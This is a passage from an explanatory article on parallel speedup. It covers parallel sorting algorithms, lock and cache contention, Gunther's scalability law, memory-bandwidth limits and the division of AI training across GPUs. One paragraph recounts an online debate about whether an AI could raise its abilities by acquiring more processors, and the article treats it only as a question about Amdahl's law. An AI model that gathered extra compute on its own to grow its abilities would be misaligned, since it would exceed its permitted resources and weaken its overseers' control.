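To raise the ceiling, several cores have to share each partition. This is difficult because an item's new place depends on how many items before it are also smaller than the pivot, and counting them seems to require going through the list in order. Powers quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in 1973 that a strategy in which each comparison determines what to compare next is "inappropriate for parallel computations".

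The usual solution appears in lecture slides by Wolfman, in *A Sophomoric Introduction to Shared-Memory Parallelism and Concurrency*. The program marks each item with a flag, 1 if it is smaller than the pivot and 0 if not, and then computes a prefix sum, which is the running total of the flags. For a flagged item, the running total is its new position. The program does the same for the remaining items and adds the number of smaller ones, which is 4 in this example:

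| Item | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Not smaller than 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| New position | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Every item now has a different destination, so eight cores could move all eight items at once. The result is 2 1 3 4 5 8 7 6, the same as before.

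A running total can be computed in parallel, although it looks sequential because each value is the previous one plus the next flag. Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer published a parallel method in 1977 that makes two sweeps over the data.

The upward sweep adds the flags in pairs, as in the pairwise sum of eight numbers. The flags 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 give pair totals of 1 1 1 1, then totals of 2 2 for the two halves, and finally the overall total of 4.

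The downward sweep computes the total of everything to the left of each group. The first half has nothing to its left, so its value is 0. The value for the second half is 2, the total of the first half. Splitting the halves in the same way gives 0 1 2 3 for the four pairs, and then 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 for the eight items. Adding each item's own flag gives 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4, the running totals in the table.

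Each sweep takes 3 rounds for eight items and 30 rounds for 2³⁰ items, so about 60 rounds replace a chain of a billion additions. The method works for any operation in which the grouping doesn't matter. For example, it could find the smallest item so far, because the smaller of two groups' minimums is the minimum of both groups together.

The span of the whole sort is now easy to estimate. The number of rounds in a sweep falls by one from each level to the next, because the lists are half as long:

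30 + 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 465

In general, the sum is (log n)(log n + 1)/2, where log n is the number of times n can be halved, so the span grows as log² n. With two sweeps and a few other steps on each level, the span is about 1,000 steps instead of two billion.

### What the redesign costs

The parallel partition does more work than the sequential one. The sequential version scans the list from both ends and swaps misplaced items, which takes a single pass and almost no extra memory. The parallel version has to set the flags, make two sweeps, move the items to a second list and perhaps copy them back.

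Suppose this makes each partition take five times as much work. The total is then 150n instead of 30n, and the redesigned program on four cores is slower than the original on one. A better plan is to share each partition among the cores only until every core has its own list, then let each core run ordinary Quicksort. The first k levels, which are shared, take 5n/p each and the other 30 − k take n/p each, so the time is about (30 + 4k)n/p. The table leaves out waiting and data movement.

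| Cores | One core per partition | Shared partitions on every level | Shared partitions on the first levels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| 64 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 35.6 |
| 256 | 14.4 | 51.2 | 124 |

On four cores the obvious version is still the best. The redesign helps on larger machines, where the obvious version's sequential partitions would leave most cores idle.

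In *Raiders of the Lost Log*, Goodrich and Sridhar (2026) observe that many classic parallel algorithms scale poorly in practice because they need extra memory at least in proportion to the input. They describe a partition that needs no second list if there are as many processors as items, because each processor holds one item privately while the running totals temporarily overwrite the list. The resulting Quicksort keeps the log² n span without using more shared memory.

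Powers described a version of quicksort that shortens the span further. It records which side of each pivot the items belong to and moves them only once, at the end. He estimated that it needs about 2.4 log n rounds of partitioning, or 72 for a billion items, but it requires a processor for every item. The kind of machine he assumed did not exist, so he tested the algorithm by simulation on a sequential computer.

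An algorithm with a short span can still be slow if its running time has a large constant factor. In 1983, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi showed how to sort n items with about n processors in time proportional to log n. According to Powers, the constant was about 6,100, so for any list with fewer than 2⁶¹⁰⁰ items, the method was slower than one from 1968 whose time grows as log² n.

### Merge sort and sample sort

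Quicksort's longest sequential step comes first, but merge sort's comes last, because merge sort sorts the two halves of a list independently and then merges them. If one core does each merge, the span is again about 2n.

Cores can share a merge by splitting it in two. Suppose the sorted halves are 1 2 5 8 and 3 4 6 7. The program picks an item near the middle of one half, such as 5, and finds where it would fit in the other half, between 4 and 6. One core can then merge 1 2 with 3 4 while another merges 5 8 with 6 7. Wolfman gives the span of the whole sort as log³ n, slightly worse than Quicksort's log² n, but merge sort guarantees its span for every list, whereas Quicksort needs reasonable pivots.

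Sample sort is closer to Quicksort but uses many pivots at once. The program sorts a small random sample of the items and picks evenly spaced values from it as pivots. With 255 pivots, it can distribute the list into 256 buckets in one pass. Each core classifies its own share of the items, a prefix sum over the bucket counts gives the position where each bucket starts, and the cores then sort the buckets independently.

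Quicksort takes eight levels to split a list into 256 parts. Sample sort needs about as many comparisons, since finding each element's bucket among 256 takes eight, but it goes through the data far fewer times.

### Measured speedups

*A Simple, Fast Parallel Implementation of Quicksort* (Tsigas and Zhang, 2003) describes a shared partition that needs neither flags nor a second list. It divides the list into blocks of 2,048 items. Each processor takes one block from the left end and one from the right, and swaps misplaced items between them until one block is finished. The processor then replaces that block with another from the same end of the list. When the blocks run out, each processor has at most one unfinished block, and a single processor handles all of these. The sequential part therefore grows with the number of processors but not with the length of the list.

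On a Sun server with 32 processors, their program sorted 64 million random integers in 5.6 seconds, compared with 139 seconds on one processor, a speedup of 25. This list needs 26 levels instead of 30, so the obvious version would reach a speedup of at most 13 on any number of processors and, by the formula above, only 10 on 32.

Tsigas and Zhang also tested a sample sort, which reached a speedup of 19.6 relative to its own, slower one-processor time. It sent all equal items to the same processor, so sorting 64 million equal integers took longer on 32 processors (179 seconds) than on one (127 seconds). Tsigas and Zhang's Quicksort took 5 seconds on 32.

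Maus (2015), in *A full parallel Quicksort algorithm for multicore processors*, divided the partition differently. Every thread partitions its own segment of the list around the same pivot. The program adds up the number of small items to find where the pivot belongs, and the threads then swap the items on the wrong side. Maus tested the program on machines with 2, 4 and 32 cores and reported that it was two to five times as fast as Java's built-in sequential sort. That is a modest gain for the largest machine, though the built-in sort is on average about 20 percent faster than the simple Quicksort that his program builds on. He expected no gain for lists shorter than 100,000 items. Starting the first thread takes two to three milliseconds, long enough for one core to sort about 50,000 numbers.

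*Parallel Partition and Merge QuickSort (PPMQSort) on Multicore CPUs* (Ranokphanuwat and Kittitornkun, 2016) reports a speedup of 12.3 with 16 threads for 200 million integers. On a 4-core processor the speedup was 4.67, more than the 4 that perfect scaling would give. Both speedups are relative to C's standard sorting function, so part of the gain may come from differences between the programs and from better use of fast memory on the chip.

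The strongest results come from IPS4o, an in-place sample sort. *In-place Parallel Super Scalar Samplesort (IPS4o)* (Axtmann, Witt and colleagues, 2017) describes the algorithm, which avoids the second list that sample sort usually needs. Each thread keeps a small buffer for every bucket. When a buffer is full, the thread writes it over a part of the list it has already read, and the threads later move these blocks to the right places. Items equal to a dividing point get their own bucket, which needs no further sorting, so equal items no longer cause problems. In *Engineering In-place (Shared-memory) Sorting Algorithms*, Axtmann, Witt and colleagues (2020) tested an improved version on four machines.

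| Program | Machine | Items | Measured speedup | Obvious Quicksort (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsigas and Zhang, Quicksort | 32 processors | 64 million integers | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Axtmann and colleagues, 2017 | 2 processors, 32 cores | 2³⁰ decimal numbers | 28.7 | 11.0 |
| Axtmann and colleagues, 2020 | 1 processor, 16 cores | 2³⁰ integers | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Axtmann and colleagues, 2020 | 2 processors, 32 cores | 2³⁰ integers | 17.5 | 11.0 |
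| Axtmann and colleagues, 2020 | 1 processor, 64 cores | 2³⁰ integers | 40.9 | 12.8 |
| Axtmann and colleagues, 2020 | 4 processors, 80 cores | 2³⁰ integers | 20.9 | 13.2 |

The calculated figures assume perfect pivots and no delays, so a real version of the obvious program would achieve less speedup. Even so, the redesigned programs beat these figures on every machine with more than 16 cores, and the best result is nearly three times the ceiling of 15. The two 32-core results for IPS4o come from the same processor model but use different types of data and different sequential baselines, so the lower speedup in 2020 does not necessarily mean the program was slower.

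A speedup is also a poor measure of how fast a program is. *Pure Borrow* (2026) tests two parallel Quicksorts, written in Haskell, on an Apple laptop with ten cores. Both were considerably faster than their own sequential version, but neither beat a well-tuned sequential sort on one core.

Programmers can also speed up sorting within a core with vector instructions, which can compare several items with the pivot at once. Axtmann and colleagues found in 2020 that such sorts did well when only some of a machine's cores were in use. The advantage can disappear when all cores are in use. A merge sort that merges with vector instructions took about five times as long as IPS4o on average to sort decimal numbers.

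GPUs usually sort with a different method, radix sort, which doesn't compare items. It goes through the numbers one digit at a time, counts how often each digit value occurs, and uses a prefix sum of the counts to work out where each item goes. *On Ray Reordering Techniques for Faster GPU Ray Tracing* (2025) reports that a radix sort on a 2018 NVIDIA graphics card sorted 2.7 billion numbers a second when given four million at a time, but only 1.6 billion a second when given one million at a time. Java's sequential sort handled roughly 7 to 10 million integers a second on Maus's machines. The GPU was several hundred times faster, but it used different hardware and a different algorithm, so this is not a speedup in the usual sense.

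### Why memory limits the redesigned versions

None of these programs comes close to the speedup its span would allow, which is in the millions for a billion items. This is mainly because sorting does very little arithmetic on each item but moves each one several times, and all the cores of a processor share its memory bandwidth. If one core can move 10 gigabytes a second and the memory can supply 200, 20 cores use all the bandwidth, and the other 44 cores of a 64-core processor do not make the sort any faster.

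This happened with IPS4o in the 2020 study. The algorithm spends part of its time comparing items and part moving blocks to their final places. On the 64-core machine, moving the blocks took 11.6 times as much total processor time as it did with a single thread. Axtmann and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to memory bottlenecks, since the threads do little in this phase except copy data.

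Speed also depends on where the data are stored. In a machine with several processors, each has its own memory and takes longer to reach the others'. In the 2017 tests, IPS4o scaled well on the first of four processors, whose memory held all the data, but adding the other three made it only 1.45 times as fast. On the 80-core machine in the later study, the program took 3.4 times as long when the whole list was in one processor's memory as when it was spread over all four.

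This explains why avoiding a second list makes IPS4o faster as well as reducing its memory use. For a list that needs only one round of splitting, Axtmann and colleagues estimate that the sequential version of IPS4o moves about 48 bytes between memory and processor for each 8-byte item, compared with more than 86 for the older sample sort it is based on. With 100 million items and a bandwidth of 200 gigabytes a second, the transfers take at least 24 milliseconds for IPS4o and 43 for the older sort, however many cores there are.

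Radix sort reaches the limit sooner because it does less calculation per item. *Brief Announcement* (2024) describes a program that builds a data structure on a 32-core machine using a highly tuned parallel radix sort. Most of the program kept getting faster with more threads, but the sorting step hardly improved beyond 8 threads. With 64 threads, sorting took nearly half the running time.

Recent designs therefore try to save memory traffic rather than shorten the span. *Parallel O(√n) Overhead LSD Radix Sort* (Clausecker and Schintke, 2026) describes a sort that reuses the space of items it has already read. It needs more bookkeeping than an ordinary radix sort but is faster on lists larger than about 2 megabytes. *FractalSortCPU* (2026) describes a radix sort whose table of counts is small enough to stay on the chip. On 16 gigabytes of data, it sorted six times as much per unit of memory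 bandwidth as the best earlier CPU program. The test used only four cores, so it doesn't show how well the program would scale to more.

Hardware with more bandwidth raises the limit, but a different limit may then apply. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) compares database programs on two NVIDIA GPUs, the small L4 and the much larger GH200. On average, the share of available bandwidth that the programs used was only a third as large on the GH200 as on the L4, because the number of instructions now limited many of them. Of the routines studied, radix sort made the fullest use of memory on both chips.

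### The sequential fraction belongs to the algorithm

Amdahl's law holds for every program in this comparison, but the sequential fraction differs between programs, even when they solve the same problem. The Karp–Flatt measure estimates this fraction from a program's speedup. For 64 million items on 32 processors, the estimate is 7.1 percent for the obvious parallel Quicksort, based on its calculated speedup, and 0.9 percent for Tsigas and Zhang's program, based on its measured speedup.

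The measure also includes delays in the hardware, so it varies between machines. For IPS4o sorting the same kind of list, it is 0.9 percent on the 64-core machine, 3.6 percent on the 80-core machine and 6.1 percent on the 16-core machine.

Showing that sorting itself cannot use many cores would require a proof that every sorting method has a long span, which is much harder than timing one program. Sorting turned out to suit many cores because the additions in its running totals can be regrouped, but researchers suspect that some other problems have no such shortcut.

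The example also counts against relying on hardware alone, because extra cores were of little use to Quicksort until people found a different way to partition a list. Going from 64 cores to 256 raises the calculated speedup of the obvious version only from 12.8 to 14.4. Sharing the early partitions among the same 256 cores raises it to 124, although memory limits would reduce that figure.

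## How much do waiting and data movement cost?

Memory bandwidth kept the redesigned sorts far below the speedup their spans would allow. It is one of several sources of delay that Amdahl's formula leaves out, and together they can make a program slower as it gains cores. Programmers can remove many of them, but not all.

Boyd-Wickizer, Clements and colleagues (2010) tested seven parallel programs on a 48-core machine for *An Analysis of Linux Scalability to Many Cores* and found all of the main kinds of delay from waiting and data movement. The programs included a mail server, a web server and a database, and most relied heavily on the Linux kernel.

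### Queues for a lock

The mail server, Exim, made the kernel consult a table of the machine's file systems dozens of times for each message. A single lock protected the table. As the team switched on more cores, threads spent more time waiting for the lock, and the number of messages each core delivered per second eventually dropped towards zero.

Linux used a spin lock here, which waiting cores check repeatedly until it is free. These checks create traffic between the processors and can also delay the core that holds the lock. Total output may then fall as cores are added, whereas under Amdahl's law it only levels off. Teodorescu describes threads that waited more than two minutes for locks in an application meant to respond within a second.

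Using many locks instead of one doesn't always help. *Five Ways to Build a Concurrent Linked List* (2026) compares ways for threads to share a list in which each item points to the next. With a single lock, when threads competed heavily for the same items, adding more threads barely raised throughput or even reduced it. Giving every item its own lock helped less than expected, because each search starts by locking the first item. A version without locks outperformed the others as the number of threads rose, as long as the threads rarely needed the same items.

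### Passing a cache line between cores

Threads can delay each other even without locks. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache, a small, fast memory that stores data in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. When one core changes a line, the copies in other caches become out of date. The hardware has to keep the copies consistent, which is called cache coherence.

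Suppose cores A and B take turns adding 1 to a counter:

1. Before A writes, the hardware finds B's copy of the line and marks it invalid.
2. A changes the counter in its own cache.
3. B no longer has a valid copy, so it fetches the line from A's cache.
4. B's write makes A's copy invalid, and A has to fetch the line back next time.

Only one core at a time can change the cache line. On the 48-core machine, a core could read its own cache in 3 clock cycles, but fetching a line that another core had just changed took hundreds. If each handover takes 240 cycles at 2.4 GHz, the cores together can update the counter at most 10 million times a second, no matter how many there are.

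Reading is much faster, because every cache can hold a valid copy at once. *Fast Concurrent Primitives Despite Contention* (2026) reports tests with up to 144 threads on 72 cores, in which each thread repeatedly accessed one of four memory locations. Reads scaled almost perfectly, but the time taken by competing updates grew in proportion to the number of threads.

Linux keeps shared counters of how many threads are using an object, such as a directory entry. Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues gave each core a small local reserve for each counter. A thread normally draws on its own core's reserve and changes the shared counter only when the reserve is empty or too large. Finding the exact total takes longer, but the kernel rarely needs it.

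Cores can also compete for a cache line without sharing any data. If eight threads each keep an 8-byte counter and the counters lie side by side, they can all fit in one line. Every update then takes the line away from the other seven threads. This is called false sharing, and programmers can prevent it by putting each counter on its own line. In Linux, some network data that every core read lay on the same line as a variable that changed often. Fixing one such line raised the throughput of memcached, which stores frequently used data for websites, by 30 percent on 48 cores.

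### Uneven work and starved cores

If 48 cores share 100 tasks of equal length, they finish 96 of them in two rounds. Four cores then run the last four tasks while the other 44 are idle. The job takes as long as three tasks, so the speedup is 33 instead of 48. Programmers call this load imbalance. It is often worse when tasks differ in length, because one long task that starts late can keep every other core waiting.

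Cores can compile most of the Linux kernel's files independently, but compilation ran 35 times as fast on 48 cores as on one. Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to steps at the beginning that run in order and a few slow tasks at the end. Starting the longest tasks first, as the team's file-indexing program did, shortens the wait at the end. Smaller tasks also help, unless they are so short that handing them out takes up much of the time. Teodorescu therefore aims for tasks of at least a millisecond.

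Cores with plenty of work may still have to wait for data. On 48 cores, a MapReduce program called Metis moved 50.0 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The highest rate measured on the machine was 51.5, so adding cores would have made almost no difference. The file indexer ran short of cache instead. The six cores on each processor shared one large cache, so as more of them sorted data, less of each core's data fitted in it and they had to fetch data from memory more often.

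### A formula for slowing down

Neil Gunther, a computer performance analyst, extended Amdahl's law to cover programs that slow down as they gain cores. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, calls the result the Universal Scalability Law:

speedup = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cores. The first coefficient, α, represents contention, the time lost waiting for something shared, such as a lock. It plays the same role as Amdahl's sequential fraction. The second, β, represents the time spent keeping data consistent between cores. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

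In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, Gunther (2008) derives the last term from exchanges between pairs of cores. If each of N cores has to exchange data with every other, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of exchanges grows roughly with the square of the number of cores.

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, with α at 0.03 and β at 0.0001. On N cores, its running time in minutes is

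time = 3 + 97/N + 0.01(N − 1)

| Cores | Sequential steps and queues | Divisible work | Keeping data consistent | Total minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 6.06 | 0.15 | 9.21 | 10.9 |
| 64 | 3 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 5.15 | 19.4 |
| 98 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 4.96 | 20.2 |
| 256 | 3 | 0.38 | 2.55 | 5.93 | 16.9 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 0.09 | 10.23 | 13.32 | 7.5 |

The program runs fastest on about 98 cores, where the time for the divided work, 97/N, equals the coordination time, 0.01N. In general, speedup peaks at √((1 − α)/β) cores. Beyond that number, another core adds more time in coordination than it saves by sharing the work. Amdahl's law with the same 3 percent would give a speedup of 29.6 on 256 cores.

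Gunther expects both coefficients, α and β, to be zero for work such as searching text in parallel, and both to be positive for programs that change shared data, such as booking systems. Programmers can estimate them from about half a dozen measurements and use them to predict where a program's performance will peak. He warns that the two numbers don't show what needs fixing.

The formula also describes a gradual decline, but some programs slow down much more abruptly. In the Linux study, the PostgreSQL database's kernel time per query rose nearly 200-fold, from 1.7 microseconds on 32 cores to 322 on 48, mainly because of a single kernel lock. Under Gunther's formula, coordination time per query could rise at most 2.3-fold over the same range. Gunther accepts that the formula cannot predict faults of this kind, so predictions far beyond the tested number of cores are risky.

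### How far signals have to travel

Light travels about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3 GHz clock, and signals in wires are slower. A core therefore cannot fetch data from more than 5 centimetres away within one cycle. Information also has to cross the whole machine before all its parts can agree on anything, such as which of two updates came first. In a machine that fills a hall 100 metres long, one crossing takes at least 1,000 cycles, and a request and its reply take at least 2,000.

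The computers in a larger machine take longer to synchronize, however good their chips are, because signals have farther to travel. At a fixed density, eight times as many computers need a building twice as long, wide and tall, which doubles the time a signal takes to cross it. Packing the computers more closely helps only until heat becomes a problem.

Most delays inside a single computer are far longer than this physical minimum. On the 48-core machine, a core waited 122 cycles for data from its own processor's memory and 503 cycles for data from the memory of the farthest processor. Light could travel about 63 metres in 503 cycles at that machine's clock speed, so nearly all of the delay came from the memory and the circuits between processors, which engineers can improve. Distance also limits latency more than throughput, including in the links between AI chips, because a long cable can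 carry many messages at once.

### Desktop programs

Many everyday programs seldom use more than two cores at a time, so they never reach these limits. Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, tested popular programs on a computer with eight cores, each able to run two threads. A person carried out each task at least five times, under Windows 7, Apple's OS X or both.

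Thread-level parallelism is the average number of threads running at once, leaving out the time when none are running. When measured on Windows, Microsoft Word had no thread running 74 percent of the time, one running 22 percent, and two running 4 percent. Its parallelism was therefore (22 × 1 + 4 × 2)/26, or about 1.2.

| Type of program | Average thread-level parallelism |
|---|---|
| Office | 1.2 |
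| Media playback | 1.5 |
| 3D games | 1.6 |
| Web browsing | 2.0 |
| Image editing and 3D modelling | 2.1 |
| Video editing and conversion | 7.4 |

Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were enough for most programs, while a similar study ten years earlier had concluded that two were enough. Having many threads made little difference by itself. The Firefox browser created 522 threads during a test, but on Windows an average of only 1.5 ran at once. The video converter Handbrake used its cores far better, processing 12.5 frames a second on two cores and 53 on eight. Its encoding method reached its limit at eight or nine threads.

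Word spent most of the test waiting for its user, which supports Jim Larus's doubt that anyone would gain much from a faster word processor.

Feng, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications*, repeated the exercise and found an average of 3.1. Most programs reached 12 threads at some point. They included newer kinds of programs, such as cryptocurrency mining, which may explain part of the rise.

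### Repairing Linux

Servers have more work to divide, and the Linux study shows how much fixing bottlenecks can achieve. Six of the seven programs ran into bottlenecks in the kernel. Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues made 16 improvements to the kernel, adding or removing 3,002 lines of code in total, and made small changes to some of the programs. They mostly used standard methods, such as giving each core its own copy of a table or list. The file indexer had used threads that shared one address space. Changing about ten lines to give each core a separate process removed its kernel bottleneck.

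PostgreSQL's own design made threads compete for only 16 locks, so the team increased the number to 1,024 and let threads avoid the locks when there was no competition. Performance still collapsed on more than 36 cores because of the kernel lock. That lock was unnecessary, and removing it ended the collapse.

After these changes, the kernel no longer limited any of the seven programs on 48 cores, but none scaled perfectly. Hardware limited four of them: the network card for two, the cache for one and memory bandwidth for one. For the other three, the limit was locks, unevenly divided work or steps that had to run in order.

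The team kept files in memory so that slow disks would not hide the other costs, but a real mail server might have reached the limit of its disks first. Andi Kleen (2010) replied in *Re: Kernel Scalability to 48 cores*, a message to the Linux developers' mailing list, that 48 cores was already a small system and that he believed developers were addressing many of the problems. His reply supports the view that such bottlenecks can be fixed, but as with Quicksort, the extra cores became useful only after people had changed the software.

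### Clusters that lose to one thread

A program can scale well and still be slow. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, compared published results for large parallel systems with simple single-threaded programs running on a laptop. They defined a system's COST as the amount of hardware it needs to beat a competent single-threaded program.

Both tests used data on 42 million Twitter accounts and 1.5 billion links. One test was PageRank, which ranks web pages or people by the links between them. The other was to find which accounts were connected, directly or through others.

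| System | Cores | PageRank (seconds) | Finding connections (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 200 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| Laptop, simple program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
| Laptop, improved program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

The improved PageRank program processed the links in an order that made better use of the cache, and kept the data in memory instead of reading them from a drive. Rearranging the links took another 179 seconds, but the program can reuse the new order. The improved program for finding connections used an algorithm that goes through the links only once. The parallel systems passed labels from account to account many times, a method that divides easily among cores but takes much more work.

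For PageRank, Naiad needed 16 cores to beat the best single-threaded program, and GraphLab needed 512. GraphX did not beat it in any of its published results. McSherry and colleagues also compared two versions of another Naiad program. The slower version sped up more as cores were added, because it did unnecessary work that the cores could share.

"Scalability! But at what COST?" acknowledges that its comparisons are not always fair. The laptop had faster cores than many clusters, and a cluster can hold more data or keep running when one computer fails. But some of the overhead was easy to avoid. Storing data in a simpler way cut the COST of the Naiad program from about 100 cores to 10.

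### Processors with more than 100 cores

A single processor can now have several times as many cores as the whole machine in the Linux study, and supplying those cores with enough memory bandwidth has become harder. *Data-Driven Prediction of Optimal MPI Rank Placement and Node Count* (2026) lists an AMD processor with 96 cores and a peak memory bandwidth of 461 gigabytes a second, and a newer one with 192 cores and 614 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth per core therefore fell from 4.8 to 3.2 gigabytes a second. *Pushing the Memory Bandwidth Wall with CXL-enabled Idle I/O Bandwidth Harvesting* (2025) gives 2.8 gigabytes a second per core for a 144-core Intel processor, and reports that many programs need about that much or more.

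The 48-core machine of 2010 had less bandwidth per core, about 1.1 gigabytes a second. That figure was measured, while AMD's figures are theoretical peaks. A modern core also does more arithmetic per second, so it needs more data.

Even programs that share no data can slow each other down. Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor*, ran up to 512 independent copies of standard test programs on a machine with two 128-core processors. Waits for memory wasted 45 percent of the opportunities to start an instruction when one copy of an ocean model was running, and 90 percent when 512 copies were. An encryption program was limited mainly by pairs of threads competing for the same core.

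Other tests show where the gains run out:

- In *QuadRank* (2026), a fast search program used all the available memory bandwidth at 92 threads on a 96-core processor. Results with 192 threads were nearly identical to those with 96. The clock also slowed from 3.7 GHz with one thread to as little as 3.0 with 192, which reduces speedup even when nothing is waiting.
- In *Testing the EPYC Conjecture on Real Hardware* (2026), a matrix multiplication program ran only 18 percent faster on 128 cores than on 64. The step from 32 cores to 64 had brought even less, about 9 percent, although all 64 were on one processor. Matrix multiplication does many calculations on each number it loads, so a better-tuned program could probably scale further.
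- In *Investigations of multi-socket high core count RISC-V for HPC workloads* (2025), a test that depends on memory bandwidth became much slower on an AMD machine at 64 and 128 cores. A machine with a less advanced processor kept gaining at those sizes, apparently because its second processor brought four more memory controllers.

Software has changed too. Kashyap and colleagues count nine multithreaded programs among the 13 integer speed tests in the 2026 SPEC suite, compared with one in the 2017 suite. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, found that programs in the new suite keep getting faster up to higher core counts than those in the old one. The organisers chose these programs to test modern processors, so they are not a random sample of ordinary software, but they show that many more kinds of program can use a large number of cores than the desktop studies might suggest.

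### Telling removable costs from permanent ones

Besides the two minimum running times set by work and span, every program has two more, which programmers can often estimate:

- the data it must move to and from memory, divided by the memory bandwidth
- the time signals need to cross the machine, multiplied by the number of crossings that must happen in order.

If a program takes much longer than the largest of the four limits, something else is slowing it down, such as a lock, false sharing or uneven work, and fixing it may help. For example, a program that must move 614 gigabytes of data on AMD's 192-core processor needs at least one second. If it takes ten seconds and the other three limits are lower, there is probably a lot to fix. If it takes 1.1 seconds, only moving less data or buying more bandwidth will make it much faster.

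A different method can lower the limits, as the redesigned sorts did for span and memory traffic. But some waiting is inherent in the task. If two customers try to book the last seat on a flight, the system has to coordinate their requests before it can answer either customer, and in a larger machine the requests may have to travel farther. Requests for different flights don't need to be coordinated, so if one has to wait for the other, the cause is the software's design.

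## Does AI training speed up with more chips, and does ability follow?

Training an AI model takes less time on more chips, but data movement and a chain of steps that must run in order limit the speedup. Most modern AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

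### Why neural networks suit parallel hardware

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices gives about 16.8 million results (4,096 × 4,096). Each result is the sum of 4,096 products, and no result depends on another, so 16.8 million cores could calculate them all at once.

The span is only 13 rounds, one for all the multiplications and 12 for adding 4,096 numbers in pairs. The work is about 137 billion operations, so the span would allow a speedup of about 10 billion times.

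Multiplying large matrices also requires little data movement relative to the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that NVIDIA's H100 GPU can do 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. With one byte per number, square matrices need about 900 rows to keep the arithmetic units busy. Splitting matrices across more chips therefore works well only until the pieces shrink to about this size. Below it, memory speed limits the computation, as it does in sorting.

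### From recurrent networks to transformers

An older type of language model, the recurrent network, reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a running summary after each one. The summary after token 1,000 depends on the summary after token 999, so a passage of 4,096 tokens takes at least 4,096 steps, one after another. Extra chips can process other passages at the same time, but they can't reduce the number of steps for any one passage.

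In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer calculates new numbers for every token from the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it, without a running summary. The training program already has the whole passage, so a layer can process all 4,096 tokens at once. In a model with 100 layers, the chain of steps that must run in order is then about 100 layers long in each direction, however long the passage is. Once trained, a transformer still has to write new text one token at a time.

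In an online debate about whether an AI could increase its abilities by acquiring more processors, a critic asked why Amdahl's law did not apply, while granting that machine learning is nearly the best case for parallel hardware. The person who had made the original argument agreed that the law applies, but answered that researchers had already largely got around such limits by replacing recurrent networks with transformers.

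The answer is fair, but the speedup came from the redesign, as it did with Quicksort. Extra processors alone would not have shortened the recurrent network's chain of dependent steps. Transformers kept two other chains, because each layer still depends on the one before it, and so does each training step.

### Dividing a training run among chips

In each training step, the program runs a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Finally, it updates the weights.

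Developers divide this work in three main ways:

| Method | What each GPU handles | When the GPUs communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Once per training step, to combine their gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight matrix | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | Each time a piece of the batch moves to the next group |

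With data parallelism, each GPU must receive about two numbers per weight in every step, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that is about 28 gigabytes. Adding GPUs hardly changes this amount, but it shrinks each GPU's share of a fixed batch, so communication takes up more of each step.

Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that developers therefore used it only over very fast links, such as those between GPUs in the same server.

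Pipeline parallelism sends less data but leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each step. Suppose a model's layers are divided into p stages and its batch into m pieces. The last stage waits p − 1 rounds for the first piece to arrive and then has m rounds of work. The backward pass has the same delay in reverse, so the idle share is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and a batch split into 32 pieces, each GPU is idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18 percent. Sending the whole batch through in one piece would leave each GPU idle for seven-eighths of the time. Using 128 pieces reduces the idle share to 5 percent, but each piece then involves smaller matrices, which can leave the GPUs waiting for memory.

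A better schedule can remove all the idle time. The other stages wait for only part of the backward calculation, so a GPU can postpone the rest until it would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that this requires about twice the memory of another common schedule and at least 2p − 1 pieces for p stages, or 15 pieces for 8 stages.

Each method requires more communication as it splits the work into more parts, so large training runs combine all three. The number of GPUs is then the product of the three splits. Training Falcon-180B used 4,096 GPUs, with the batch split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways. Some models also have separate "expert" sections, which developers can place on different GPUs.

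### The steps that must follow one another

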